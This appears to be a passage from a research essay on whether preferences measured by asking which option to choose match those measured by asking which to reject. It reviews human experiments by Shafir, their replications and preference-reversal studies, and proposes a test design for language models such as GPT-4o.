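In a more/less test, balancing produces the same 50–50 split whether a model is indifferent or fails to read the question. The four cases below show how a model might answer when it either has no preference about a pair or prefers x enough to choose it 80 percent of the time.

| How the model answers | P_choose(x) | P_reject(x) | E(x) |
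|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers x and understands both questions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Answers "A" to both questions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Prefers x, but answers "A" to every reject question | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Prefers x, but treats "less" as "more" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A model that always answers "A" to both questions gets a perfect E of zero, whether it is indifferent or doesn't understand the questions. If it does this only when asked which option to reject, its preferences appear weaker in that frame, even though it hasn't expressed any there.

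A researcher could separate these cases by varying one of the options. They could ask GPT-4o again whether it prefers the car or the money less, using many amounts between $1,000 and $10,000. If its order effects express indifference, it should name the money in both orders at low amounts, name the car in both orders at high amounts, and give the same letter in both orders over roughly the same range of amounts as in the choose frame. If it gives the same letter in both orders at every amount, it isn't using the reject question to compare the options.

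### What models of choice predict

If a model answers both questions about a pair from one set of noisy totals, E must be zero. De Palma and Kilani (2023) state this as an identity between best and worst choices in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*.

The model might instead judge how bad each outcome is separately, with new noise. E is still zero if the difference between the two noise terms is symmetric, that is, as likely to favour x by a given amount as to favour y by the same amount. This holds for the bell curves in the Thurstonian formula and whenever the two noise terms are independent draws from one distribution. So the standard models all predict mirror images for pairs if the values and the spread of the noise are the same in both frames.

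With three or more options, a perfectly consistent respondent can appear inconsistent. This follows from a model R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, in which each option has a positive value v and a person chooses it with probability v divided by the sum of the values of all the options offered. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model with v = e^u.

Take two good outcomes with v = 10 each and a bad one with v = 1. Luce's model predicts that the bad outcome comes first 1/21 of the time and beats each good outcome 1/11 of the time. de Palma and Kilani show how to get from these figures to the probability that it comes last:

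1 − 1/11 − 1/11 + 1/21 = 0.866

Suppose the "which is worst?" answers also follow Luce's model. To match the same odds within pairs, each option needs a badness of 1/v, so the bad outcome has a badness of 1 and the good ones 0.1 each. The bad outcome then comes last with probability 1 / 1.2 = 0.833. This differs from the earlier result, even though the odds within every pair are exactly reversed.

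This is an instance of a general theorem. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, credits it to Block and Marschak, who extended a result of Luce's, and gives a short proof. It combines three assumptions:

1. A person's choices and rankings come from the same random utilities.
2. The person produces a ranking through a series of independent choices, picking the top option, then the next, and so on.
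3. The direction of the ranking makes no difference, so someone who ranks three tones from loudest to softest is as likely to produce a given order as someone who ranks them from softest to loudest.

Each assumption sounds harmless, but together they imply that the person is indifferent among all the options. de Palma and Kilani reach the same conclusion without assuming independent choices. They show that if the same ranking probabilities underlie both best and worst choices, both can follow Luce's model only when every option is equally likely to be ranked first.

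Yellott traces the problem to the shape of the noise. The noise distribution that produces Luce's model has a longer tail on one side. Turning "best" into "worst" reverses the sign of every total, so the long tail switches sides and the noise no longer produces Luce's model. This doesn't matter for pairs, because the asymmetry cancels when one noise term is subtracted from the other. Thurstone's bell curve is symmetric, so it gives mirror-image rankings for any number of options.

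The practical effect is small. In a computer search with three options, Yellott found that the probability of any ranking never differed by more than 0.05 between the two directions. The choice of formula might therefore explain a small mismatch among three or four options, but a large one would need another explanation.

These issues matter in best–worst scaling, a survey method in which people name the best and worst of several options. *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (Marley and Louviere, 2005) develops three overlapping classes of models that relate the two kinds of choice in different ways. *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice* (Marley, Flynn and Louviere, 2008) defines the widely used maxdiff model, in which the probability that someone names x as best and y as worst is proportional to b(x) / b(y), where b is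 an option's value on a single scale. Because the same values determine both choices, using maxdiff means assuming that "best" and "worst" answers reveal the same preferences.

Survey data don't always support this. *What are colorectal cancer survivors' preferences for dietary advice?* reports significantly different willingness-to-pay values when it analyses best and worst choices separately. A change in strength alone wouldn't explain this, because willingness to pay is a ratio of two estimated effects, and extra noise that shrank both equally would leave the ratio unchanged. One suggested explanation is that people use simpler rules to pick the worst option. In that survey, almost everyone except younger men picked advice by email as worst, perhaps without considering the rest of the package.

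Best–worst questions are a poor way to test language models for a more/less inconsistency. A respondent who names the best and the worst together can't name the same option twice, so with only two options the two answers always give the same ordering. With larger sets, it is hard to tell whether a single set of preferences could have produced all the answers. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) proposed a list of inequalities as a complete test. However, *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations* (Colonius, 2024) reports a proof by Jean-Paul Doignon that answers about four or more options can satisfy these inequalities without fitting any random utility model. Asking about pairs, with each question in its own conversation, avoids both problems.

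### A workable design

A study of moderate size might use 100 outcomes and 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs, with 20 answers for each combination of frame and order. That comes to 80,000 answers, less than half the number Mazeika and colleagues collected for each model. The researcher should draw the pairs at random before seeing any answers. The procedure in *Utility Engineering* selects pairs that look close in the choose frame, and some of those look close only by chance. Those pairs would tend to look less close in the reject frame, which would create a mismatch even if the model's preferences were the same in both frames.

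Some of the pairs should have an obvious order, such as receiving $10 or $1,000, to check that the model understands both questions. The value ladders of Ajayi and colleagues would also work, since models almost always picked the better of two versions when they compared them directly. The model should answer these pairs in both frames, in the same format as the real questions. If it says it prefers $1,000 less, the problem is with the "less" question, and a mismatch on other pairs is little evidence about its values. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model might understand "less" in easy comparisons but misread it in hard ones.

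**A baseline for noise.** With n answers per frame, the standard error of E for one pair is

√( [P_choose(1 − P_choose) + P_reject(1 − P_reject)] / n )

In the strength-change example, where E was 0.11, the standard error of E is 0.15 with 20 answers per frame. Getting the standard error down to half of E takes about 145 answers per frame, so single pairs will rarely be informative and most of the evidence has to come from averages over many pairs.

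The sign of E depends on which outcome in a pair is called x, so averaging E across pairs requires a rule for choosing x. Letting x be the winner in the choose frame biases the average. If a model answers at random, the more popular outcome in 20 choose-frame answers gets about 59 percent of them on average, while its expected share in the reject frame is 50 percent. The average E would be about 0.09, nearly as large as in the strength-change example, even though the model has no preferences. To avoid this, the researcher can use half of the choose answers to decide which outcome is x and the other half to calculate E.

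To judge the size of E, the study also needs to measure, as baselines, how much the shares change when the researcher repeats the choose question word for word and when the researcher rewords it without reversing it. Counts of order reversals need the same baselines. If a model has a 55 percent chance of choosing x over y each time, it will still choose y in most of 20 answers about a quarter of the time, so some pairs will appear to reverse even when the researcher asks the same question twice.

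**Joint and separate fits.** The scales can then be compared through a few nested models. Let s be 1 when x is listed first and −1 when it is listed second. A joint Bradley–Terry model for the log-odds that the model names x is

choose frame: (ux − uy) + p·s

reject frame: −k(ux − uy) + q·s

Here p and q are the position biases in the two frames, and k measures how strongly the utilities influence the reject answers. If k is 1, the frames are mirror images. A k of 0.5 corresponds to the change in strength in the example above. If k is 0, the reject answers don't depend on the utilities, and if k is −1, the model answers as though "less" meant "more".

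The researcher fits this model three times, with k fixed at 1, with k free, and with a separate set of utilities for each frame. Each version then predicts answers to pairs left out of the fit. If freeing k improves the predictions and separate utilities add nothing, the frames differ only in strength. If separate utilities predict better still, the relative values of some outcomes change with the question, and the two fitted scales will show which outcomes change rank.

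The researcher can fit a separate scale to each frame and correlate the two. The reject frame gives a scale of badness, so its sign is flipped first. Noise keeps the correlation below 1 even if the underlying values are identical, so the researcher compares it with the highest correlation that could be expected given the noise. Suppose two scales fitted to separate halves of the choose answers correlate at 0.96, and two fitted to separate halves of the reject answers correlate at 0.81. The highest correlation we could expect between a half-sample choose scale and a half-sample reject scale is √(0.96 × 0.81), or about 0.88. An observed correlation of 0.85 would then be close to perfect agreement, while 0.60 would fall well short of it.

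A correlation does not detect a uniform change in strength, so the design also estimates k. It is also insensitive to pairs with similar utilities, so the researcher should report E separately for close and distant pairs, using a separate batch of answers to classify them. Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency is mostly expected noise on close pairs but a real error on distant ones. Across their 12 combinations of model and dataset, how well a model recovered the human ranking correlated at 0.90 with its consistency on distant pairs and at 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs.

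To show that the two frames agree, the researcher has to set a margin in advance, such as an average E between −0.05 and 0.05, and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small study can miss a large effect. Fitch applied this kind of test to position bias, with a margin of 0.15 in log-odds and 13 word pairs, and could not establish that the bias was negligible in any of the ten versions of the prompt.

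## Human experiments on choosing and rejecting

Decades before anyone built a utility scale for a language model, psychologists asked some people which of two options they would choose and others which they would reject. In *Choosing versus rejecting*, Shafir compared an enriched option, which has strong good features and strong bad ones, with an impoverished option that is average throughout. He predicted that the percentage of people choosing the enriched option and the percentage rejecting it would add up to more than 100.

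In the custody problem, 170 participants imagined serving on the jury in a messy divorce. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work travel and minor health problems. Sixty-four percent of the participants who had to award custody named Parent B, as did 55 percent of those who had to deny it, which gives the total of 119 percent mentioned earlier.

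Seven other problems had the same design. One paired a vacation spot that had gorgeous beaches, very cold water and strong winds with a spot that was average in every respect. Another paired a good ice cream with an excellent one that was high in cholesterol. In a pair of lotteries, the impoverished option was a 50 percent chance of $50, and the enriched option was an 80 percent chance of $150 with a 20 percent chance of losing $10. The enriched lottery was chosen by 75 percent of participants when asked which they preferred, and by 50 percent when asked which they would give up. In all eight problems, the percentages choosing and rejecting the enriched option added up to more than 100, ranging from 110 to 125.

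Most of these results are strength changes. Of the seven problems with two options, only the custody problem had the same majority answer in both frames. But the group that denied custody had only about 85 people, so 55 percent is not reliably more than half.

Each participant saw only one version of a problem, so Shafir never observed anyone contradicting themselves. If every participant had a fixed answer to both custody questions, at least 19 percent of them would have named Parent B both times. If people's answers are partly random, we can't infer that minimum.

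### Compatibility and accentuation

Shafir's explanation was compatibility, the tendency to give good features more weight when choosing and bad features more weight when rejecting. This would make an enriched option more likely to be both chosen and rejected.

Two years later, Yoav Ganzach reported the opposite pattern, in which people favored the enriched option more when rejecting than when choosing. In 1997 Douglas Wedell proposed an explanation for both results, which Ganzach (2025) describes in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*. Shafir's enriched options were mostly more attractive than their alternatives, while Ganzach's were less attractive. Wedell suggested that choosing magnifies the overall difference in attractiveness between options, an effect called accentuation, because people feel a greater need to justify a choice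 than a rejection. People would therefore favor the enriched option more when choosing if it is the more attractive one, and more when rejecting if it is the less attractive one.

In *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect*, Chen and Proctor (2017) examined the two accounts in online experiments and a laboratory experiment with eye tracking. They attribute accentuation to effort, arguing that rejecting is harder than choosing and leaves people with less attention for telling the options apart.

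Ganzach shows that noisier answers when people reject could alone push an option's total, the percentage who choose it plus the percentage who reject it, above 100. Erratic answers to reject questions would have the same effect in a language model. If noise moves the share favoring the more popular option r points closer to 50 when people reject, that option's total is 100 + r.

Wedell's version and the noise version are hard to tell apart from the answers alone. In both, the gap between the options is larger in the choose frame, and the data don't show which frame reflects the preference's proper strength.

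Compatibility and accentuation make the same prediction when the enriched option is more attractive than its rival, and opposite predictions when it is less attractive. The table below gives a made-up example in which the rival is worth 0 in both frames and the Bradley–Terry formula converts values into percentages. For compatibility, the more attractive enriched option has 4 units of good features and 2 of bad ones, and the less attractive one has 2 good and 4 bad. The weights are those from the previous section (0.6 for good and 0.4 for bad, swapped when people reject). For accentuation, the enriched option is worth 1.0 more or less than its rival when people choose, and 0.5 more or less when they reject.

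| Enriched option | Compatibility: % chosen + % rejected | Accentuation: % chosen + % rejected |
|---|---|---|
| More attractive than its rival | 83 + 40 = 123 | 73 + 38 = 111 |
| Less attractive than its rival | 40 + 83 = 123 | 27 + 62 = 89 |

So an experiment that separates the two needs an enriched option that most people dislike. Few of Shafir's problems have one because, as he later explained, he started with options people preferred and then added drawbacks so that people would also reject them.

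In the seventh problem, participants voted for the president of a town council. Candidate A was a local businessman who enjoyed camping and had two children at the local school. Candidate B had served honorably as the council's vice president and raised money for a children's hospital, but had also bragged about his promiscuity and refused to disclose his tax records. Candidate B received 21 percent of the votes, and 92 percent of those asked whom they would not vote for named him. These percentages add up to 113. Compatibility predicts a total above 100, whereas accentuation predicts a total below 100.

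Ganzach writes that the two accounts explain the 1993 results equally well, because the enriched option was more attractive in each problem. That is wrong for the council election, where the result favors compatibility.

### Repeating the experiments

Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tried to replicate 28 published findings at many sites. They gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries and found a small effect in the opposite direction: the percentage who awarded custody to Parent B and the percentage who denied it to Parent B added up to slightly less than 100%. Ganzach notes that only three of the 28 effects reversed direction, and that the custody reversal was by far the strongest.

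Shafir objected that the project had tested only one of the eight problems and had not varied the order in which the parents were listed. The second objection matters because position bias alone could produce a small effect.

*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) addressed both objections. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, then gave all eight original problems to 1,026 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do small tasks for pay. Each person answered every problem in the same frame, and the researchers varied the order of the options. This test was much more sensitive than the original study, which had between 139 and 424 participants per problem.

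The table shows the percentages choosing and rejecting the enriched option in the seven problems with two options.

| Problem | 1993: chosen + rejected | 2021: chosen + rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64 + 55 = 119 | 54.3 + 47.5 = 101.8 |
| Vacation | 67 + 48 = 115 | 44.4 + 51.4 = 95.8 |
| University course | 75 + 35 = 110 | 54.5 + 40.6 = 95.1 |
| Lottery ($150 prize) | 75 + 50 = 125 | 81.7 + 31.3 = 113.0 |
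| Lottery ($100 prize) | 77 + 40 = 117 | 85.2 + 33.4 = 118.6 |
| Ice cream | 72 + 45 = 117 | 56.4 + 46.9 = 103.3 |
| Council election | 21 + 92 = 113 | 9.3 + 70.9 = 80.2 |

The effect replicated in the two lottery problems. The custody, vacation, course and ice cream problems showed no clear effect, and the council election problem showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. No majority gave the same answer in both frames on any of the seven problems.

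The researchers summarize each result with Cohen's d, a standardized effect size where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. A positive d here means that people favored the enriched option more when choosing than when rejecting. Averaged over all eight problems, d was 0.38 in the original study and −0.01 in the replication.

That second average depends on a questionable way of scoring the eighth problem, which had three lotteries. Participants in the choose frame picked one lottery, and those in the reject frame eliminated two, one after the other. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that 68.1 percent chose the enriched lottery and 21.8 percent rejected it, and they count this as an effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.22). But the 21.8 percent is the enriched lottery's share of all eliminations. Their test statistics match a count of 1,538 answers, one from each of the 514 people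 who chose and two from each of the 512 who rejected.

Counted by person, about 44 percent eliminated the enriched lottery at some point. Adding the 68 percent who chose it gives 112, which is in the original direction. Shafir reported 61 and 56 percent for this problem. His 56 percent is too high for him to have used the replicators' method, which counts each lottery's share of all eliminations. Nobody can eliminate the same lottery twice, so that share can't exceed half.

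With this correction, all three lottery problems replicate, d for the eighth problem becomes about 0.24, and the average over the eight problems rises to about 0.05. This average is still far below 0.38, so the correction doesn't change the replication's main conclusion that the 1993 materials no longer produce a general excess for enriched options.

### One multiplier fits the replication

The 2021 results fit accentuation much better than they fit the expectation that every enriched option's total would exceed 100. The enriched option's total was well above 100 in the two lottery problems, where most people liked it, and well below 100 in the council election, where most people disliked it. In the other four problems, opinion was fairly evenly divided and the totals were close to 100.

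Chandrashekar and colleagues tested this with a regression on 7,182 answers. They measured how attractive each enriched option was by the percentage of people who favored it, averaged over both frames. The effect of the frame depended strongly on this measure, in the way Wedell predicted. This test is somewhat circular, because the measure comes from the same answers it helps to predict. However, every participant also rated each option from "very bad" to "very good" after deciding, and the researchers got the same result with those ratings.

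In the model from the previous section, rejecting multiplies the log-odds gap between two options by a factor k. With k = 0.43 for all seven problems, we can predict how many people will keep the enriched option when rejecting from how many pick it when choosing. In the council election, 9.3 percent chose Candidate B, so the model predicts that 27 percent would keep him when rejecting, and 29 percent did. For the lottery with the $100 prize, the prediction is 68 percent and the result was 67 percent. Six of the seven predictions are within about 3 percentage points of the results. I chose k to fit these same data, but a single value that fits six problems so closely is still informative.

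The exception is the course problem, where the prediction is 52 percent and the result was 59. The wording may explain the difference, because participants were asked which course to postpone, not which to reject. *Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility* gives the reject question as which course "would you leave for later", and the scenario says that the student must eventually take both.

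The ratings also suggest that the frame changed people's answers more than their opinions. Participants who had rejected and those who had chosen rated the enriched options almost identically, with differences in d between 0.00 and 0.09. They gave these ratings on a separate page with its own wording, so any effect of the frame may not have carried over to the ratings. But the results fit the idea that both groups valued the options the same way and that those who rejected acted on their values less accurately.

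It is especially plausible that some participants may have misread the question about the lotteries. The enriched lottery with the $150 prize is worth $118 on average, and the other is worth $25. Only someone with an extreme dislike of losing $10 would prefer the other lottery, yet 31 percent of the 2021 participants gave up the enriched one. If a quarter of the participants overlooked "give up" and named the lottery they wanted, an 82 percent majority for the enriched lottery would shrink to 66 percent, close to the actual 69 percent.

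The 1993 results follow a different pattern, which no single multiplier can describe. In log-odds, the enriched option did better in the choose frame by between 0.5 and 1.1 in all seven problems, including the council election. Compatibility predicts a roughly constant bonus like this when the enriched options have similar amounts of good and bad in them. We would also see this bonus if people tended to name the more prominent option whichever question they were asked.

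The council election is the hardest result to explain. People disliked Candidate B in both studies, but the frame had opposite effects. In 1993, 21 percent favored him when choosing and 8 percent when rejecting. In 2021, 9 percent favored him when choosing and 29 percent when rejecting.

Ganzach suggests that the two groups of participants differed in effort. Shafir's were Princeton students, and online workers may have been less motivated to think through the harder reject question, which would explain why noise dominated in 2021. However, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that excluding people who failed attention checks or admitted to not taking the survey seriously did not change their findings. This is some evidence against Ganzach's explanation, though people who pass an attention check can still misread a question about lotteries.

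Laran and Wilcox (2011), in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration Preference Inconsistent Alternatives*, found that people asked to reject an option think more about the one they like less. That option gains support if its features are appealing and may lose support if they are unappealing. Candidate B has both kinds, so the outcome could depend on whether people think about the hospital or the tax records. This explanation could fit almost any result for an enriched option unless someone measures beforehand which features people notice.

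### Had the parents changed?

Shafir and Cheek argue that the replications failed because the materials were out of date. In their view, the custody problem tests compatibility only if people see Parent A as neutral and Parent B as a mixture of good and bad. In 2022, they asked 172 people to rate each feature from −5 to 5 and found that Parent A no longer seemed neutral. "Average working hours" got 2.0, "reasonable rapport with the child" got 2.4 and "relatively stable social life" got 2.6.

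Their ratings support this argument. Parent A's good features now add up to about 10 and Parent B's to about 7. Parent A has no bad features, and Parent B's add up to about 2.5. When people choose, the extra weight on good features helps Parent A slightly more than the reduced weight on bad features helps Parent B. The two effects nearly cancel, so compatibility no longer predicts an excess for Parent B. A total near 100 in the 2021 replication is therefore weak evidence against compatibility.

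By the same sums, Parent A scores higher than Parent B, 10 to 4.5, so accentuation predicts a total below 100 for Parent B, which is what *Many Labs 2* found. But summed ratings are a crude measure of overall preference. The 2021 participants who were asked which parent to award custody to rated the two almost equally overall, and a small majority chose Parent B.

Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the problem and preregistered both studies. In the first, Parent A had trivial features, such as not being great at telling jokes and having mild dietary restrictions. Parent B had a fairly close relationship with the child, an above-average income and light working hours, but had a couple of drinks almost every night and was not very strict about household rules. When 272 people were asked which parent should be awarded custody, 71 percent chose Parent B. When 280 others were asked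 which parent should be denied custody, 57 percent chose Parent B.

In the second version, Parent B was word for word the enriched parent of 1993, and only three of Parent A's five features were new. Parent B's percentages were 67 and 52, and their total of 119 matched the original study. Changing only Parent A restored the effect, which is good evidence that Parent A was part of the problem.

A total above 100 in these new versions doesn't by itself favor compatibility over accentuation. In the first version, Parent B's features add up to about 5 and Parent A's to about 0, so both accounts predict a total above 100. A majority also denied custody to the parent whom a majority had chosen, which is more informative. Neither noise nor accentuation can produce that reversal. Noise can at most weaken a preference until the answers are evenly split, and accentuation changes only the size of a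 difference, not its direction.

The 57 percent who denied custody to Parent B are about 2.3 standard errors above half, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 52 percent in the second version could easily have come from an even split. The first version is therefore the best evidence in this series of an order reversal that isn't just noise. The reversal could still be specific to denying custody, since people might regard nightly drinking as grounds for keeping a child away from a parent without giving it more weight in general.

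In a published reply, the replicators point out that the 1993 paper gives no ratings of individual features. The only check it reports is that at least 85 percent of 26 people agreed that the enriched option offered more reasons both for and against it. Shafir and Cheek acknowledge that the original ratings no longer exist. So nobody can show that people's view of Parent A changed between 1993 and 2022, though by 2022 people clearly did not see Parent A as neutral.

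The replicators also object that the new evidence covers one of the eight problems, and that Shafir and Cheek did not register in advance how they would select features or what counted as neutral. The replicators argue that no result could count against the theory if researchers can blame any failure on outdated materials.

I think this last objection is a strong reason to demand more of future studies, but it is weaker against the new custody experiments, because Shafir and Cheek fixed the features before they collected the answers and both experiments could have failed. The objection is stronger against the problems they did not update. In the council election, for example, it is hard to see how refusing to disclose tax records could have become a good feature, or raising money for a children's hospital a bad one. Changed attitudes might explain a weaker effect there, but the replication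 found a strong effect in the opposite direction.

The two sides disagree less about the data than their titles and abstracts suggest. Shafir and Cheek also failed to replicate the 1993 result when they ran the original custody problem in 2021. They accept that accentuation and simple response errors both contribute to the difference between choosing and rejecting. The replicators never claimed to have ruled out compatibility.

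Ganzach treats compatibility and accentuation as separate processes that can operate together. Compatibility depends on how much an option's features vary, and accentuation depends on how good the option is overall. He considers the evidence for accentuation much stronger, and says that the only choose/reject study he knows of that clearly fits compatibility asked people to judge options rather than choose between them. His review doesn't discuss the two new custody experiments. He calls for a preregistered experiment in which the enriched options are less attractive than their rivals, which would test the two accounts directly against each other.

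### What to expect from language models

Whether people contradict themselves when the question is reversed depends on the features of the options and on how attractive each option is overall. The human results therefore don't support a general prediction that a model will contradict itself.

The best-supported prediction is that models, if they are like the 2021 participants, will prefer the same outcome in both frames but less strongly in the reject frame. This should hold for any pair with a clear favorite, whether or not either outcome is enriched. With k = 0.43, the favorite's total would exceed 100 by at most about 18 percentage points, which would happen when the model chooses the favorite about 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o's average in *Utility Engineering* is close to that 90 percent, so an effect of this size should be easy to detect.

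Order reversals should be rarer and occur mainly when an enriched outcome competes with a bland one of similar overall value. Most of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are single events, such as receiving a kayak, so compatibility can have little effect on them. To test for these reversals, a researcher would have to write new outcomes, such as a city that gains a major hospital but loses its largest park, paired with a city that repaves a few roads.

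Varying the size of the loss would then provide the test Ganzach asks for. If the model weighs good and bad features differently in the two frames, the enriched outcome's total should stay above 100 even when the loss is large enough to make that outcome the less popular one. If the reject frame only weakens preferences, the total should fall to 100 when the loss makes the two outcomes equally popular, and below 100 when the loss is larger.

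The dispute over the custody problem suggests some precautions. A researcher should have the model rate each feature separately beforehand, and decide in advance which ratings count as good, bad and neutral. The ratings should come from the model being tested, since two models may disagree about a feature, as people in different decades might. The outcomes should also be new, because a model may have learned Shafir's problems and their results from its training data.

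The wording of the question also matters. Shafir's participants were asked what to deny, cancel, give up or postpone, not which option they preferred less. If a model's answers conflict when it is asked which parent to deny custody, but not when it is asked which parent it prefers less, the cause is more likely to be its associations with denying than an unstable ranking of the parents.

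## Preference reversals and what they imply about underlying values

People who choose or reject compare the same two options side by side. Psychologists found a larger and more reliable inconsistency between choices and prices. Many people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down, a pattern known as a preference reversal. Preference reversals started a long argument about whether people have a ranking of the options before anyone asks for one, and the same argument now applies to language models.

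### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value (the average result over many plays). In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

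In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would prefer to play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. No money changed hands. If the same values lie behind both answers, the bet a person picks should also get the higher price. These are the combined results for six pairs:

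| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet 51 percent of the time but gave it the higher price only 12 percent of the time. Of these students, 127 gave the long shot the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

The prices for the long shots caused most of the reversals. On average, students priced the safer bets 7 cents below expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward too little for the bet's other features, while a person choosing between two bets has no such starting point.

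A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, showed that choices and prices depended on different features. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safer bet's, the more people chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher, and at −0.03 with the number who chose the safer bet. Participants named the most they would pay for a bet, which brought the average price of a long shot down to 4 cents below expected value. Reversals became less common but still occurred.

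In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, under rules that made honest pricing the best strategy. They still chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 32 percent of cases, and chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher in 5 percent.

A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available shows how someone with such a pattern could lose points. One student chose the safer bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safer bet. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then own no bets, just as at the start, but have 150 fewer points. This is called a money pump because the experimenter could repeat these trades. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after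 a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected how they felt.

Preference reversals also occur outside student samples. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found reversals for bets with both positive and negative expected value.

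The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to make preference reversals disappear. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed many possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. To test the role of incentives, they paid one group a flat fee and let another play for real money. Real money did not remove the effect. When participants chose the safer bet, they then priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time in the flat-fee group and 70 percent of the time in the real-money group.

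### How much of it could be noise

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether careless answers alone could explain their results. They assumed that each person has one ranking and sometimes reports it wrongly, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. No pair of error rates fitted the results exactly. The closest case they considered would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but the observed rates were 42.5 percent and 3.1 percent.

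Noise that affects one task much more than the other can also give a lopsided result, which weakens this argument. Suppose everyone chooses by tossing a coin but prices the long shot higher 88 percent of the time. Then 44 percent of answers will show the usual reversal and 6 percent the opposite one, which is close to the first experiment's figures. Other evidence counts against coin-tossing. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.94, no lower for the preferences they later reversed. The choices in the second experiment also followed the size of the possible loss too closely to be random.

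O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that if a person has one stable ranking and the noise in each task is symmetric, the share of choices and the share of prices that favour the safer option must fall on the same side of one half. The two shares can still be far apart. Someone who chooses the safer option 55 percent of the time and prices it higher 95 percent of the time may simply choose more erratically than they price. Groups are harder to judge, because people who each pass this test can produce a much wider range of combined shares.

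They applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments. In most of them, people appeared more cautious when choosing than when setting prices, as the standard account predicts. But even under their strictest assumptions, only 20 percent of the experiments had results that stable preferences and chance could not explain.

That is a large correction to the usual reading of this literature, but it doesn't show that preferences are stable. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that tests on group totals have little power to detect a change in preferences. Using data that linked choices and prices from the same people, and assuming that both preferences and noise follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 sets of results. Choices were more cautious in about half of the sets and prices in the other half, which is not the pattern most researchers expected. When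 a sure amount was set against a lottery with two outcomes, people were more cautious in choosing than in pricing. When the lottery had three outcomes, they were more cautious in pricing.

The individual version of this test is hard to run on people but well suited to language models. A researcher can ask one model the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations and check whether both shares are above one half or both are below it, just as in a more/less test.

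### Intransitive choices or distorted prices

Even a real reversal has several possible causes. One is that the choices are intransitive. A person might prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safer bet. Each price could then accurately reflect how that bet compares with cash, and the mistake would be to assume that people have a ranking at all. Some economists took this explanation seriously because regret theory allows such cycles. In that theory, the appeal of a bet depends on what the alternative would have paid.

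Another possibility is that choices are transitive but prices don't match them. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman told these possibilities apart by also asking people to choose between each bet in a pair and the same sure amount of cash.

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $7. The prices imply that this person would take the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. The actual choices show which price, if any, was out of line. These are the shares of reversals with each pattern:

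| Choices involving the cash | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over cash, cash over safer bet | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| Cash over both bets | Long shot overpriced | 65.5% |
| Both bets over cash | Safer bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Safer bet over cash, cash over long shot | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

In about 84 percent of the reversals, the person priced the long shot higher than their own choices implied. Only a tenth involved a cycle of preferences, and some of those may have been mistakes.

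Economists had shown that the usual method of rewarding honest prices works only if people obey a particular axiom of expected utility theory, so a reversal might mean that people violate the axiom, not that their ranking of the bets changes. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman still found reversals in a version that used the prices only to rank the bets. They picked at random whether the person's choice or the price ranking would decide which bet was played.

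"Overpriced" here means priced higher than choices imply, and the experiment can't show that choices measure values more accurately than prices do. It does show that answers can be consistent within one task and still conflict with answers to another. Most of the people who reversed their preferences were also transitive, so GPT-4o's low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* doesn't guarantee that its choices would match its prices.

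### Why the task changes the weights

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a paper that first appeared in 1988, proposed that people give the features of an option different weights in different tasks. A simple version for bets multiplies the prize x by the chance of winning p raised to a power θ:

value = p^θ × x

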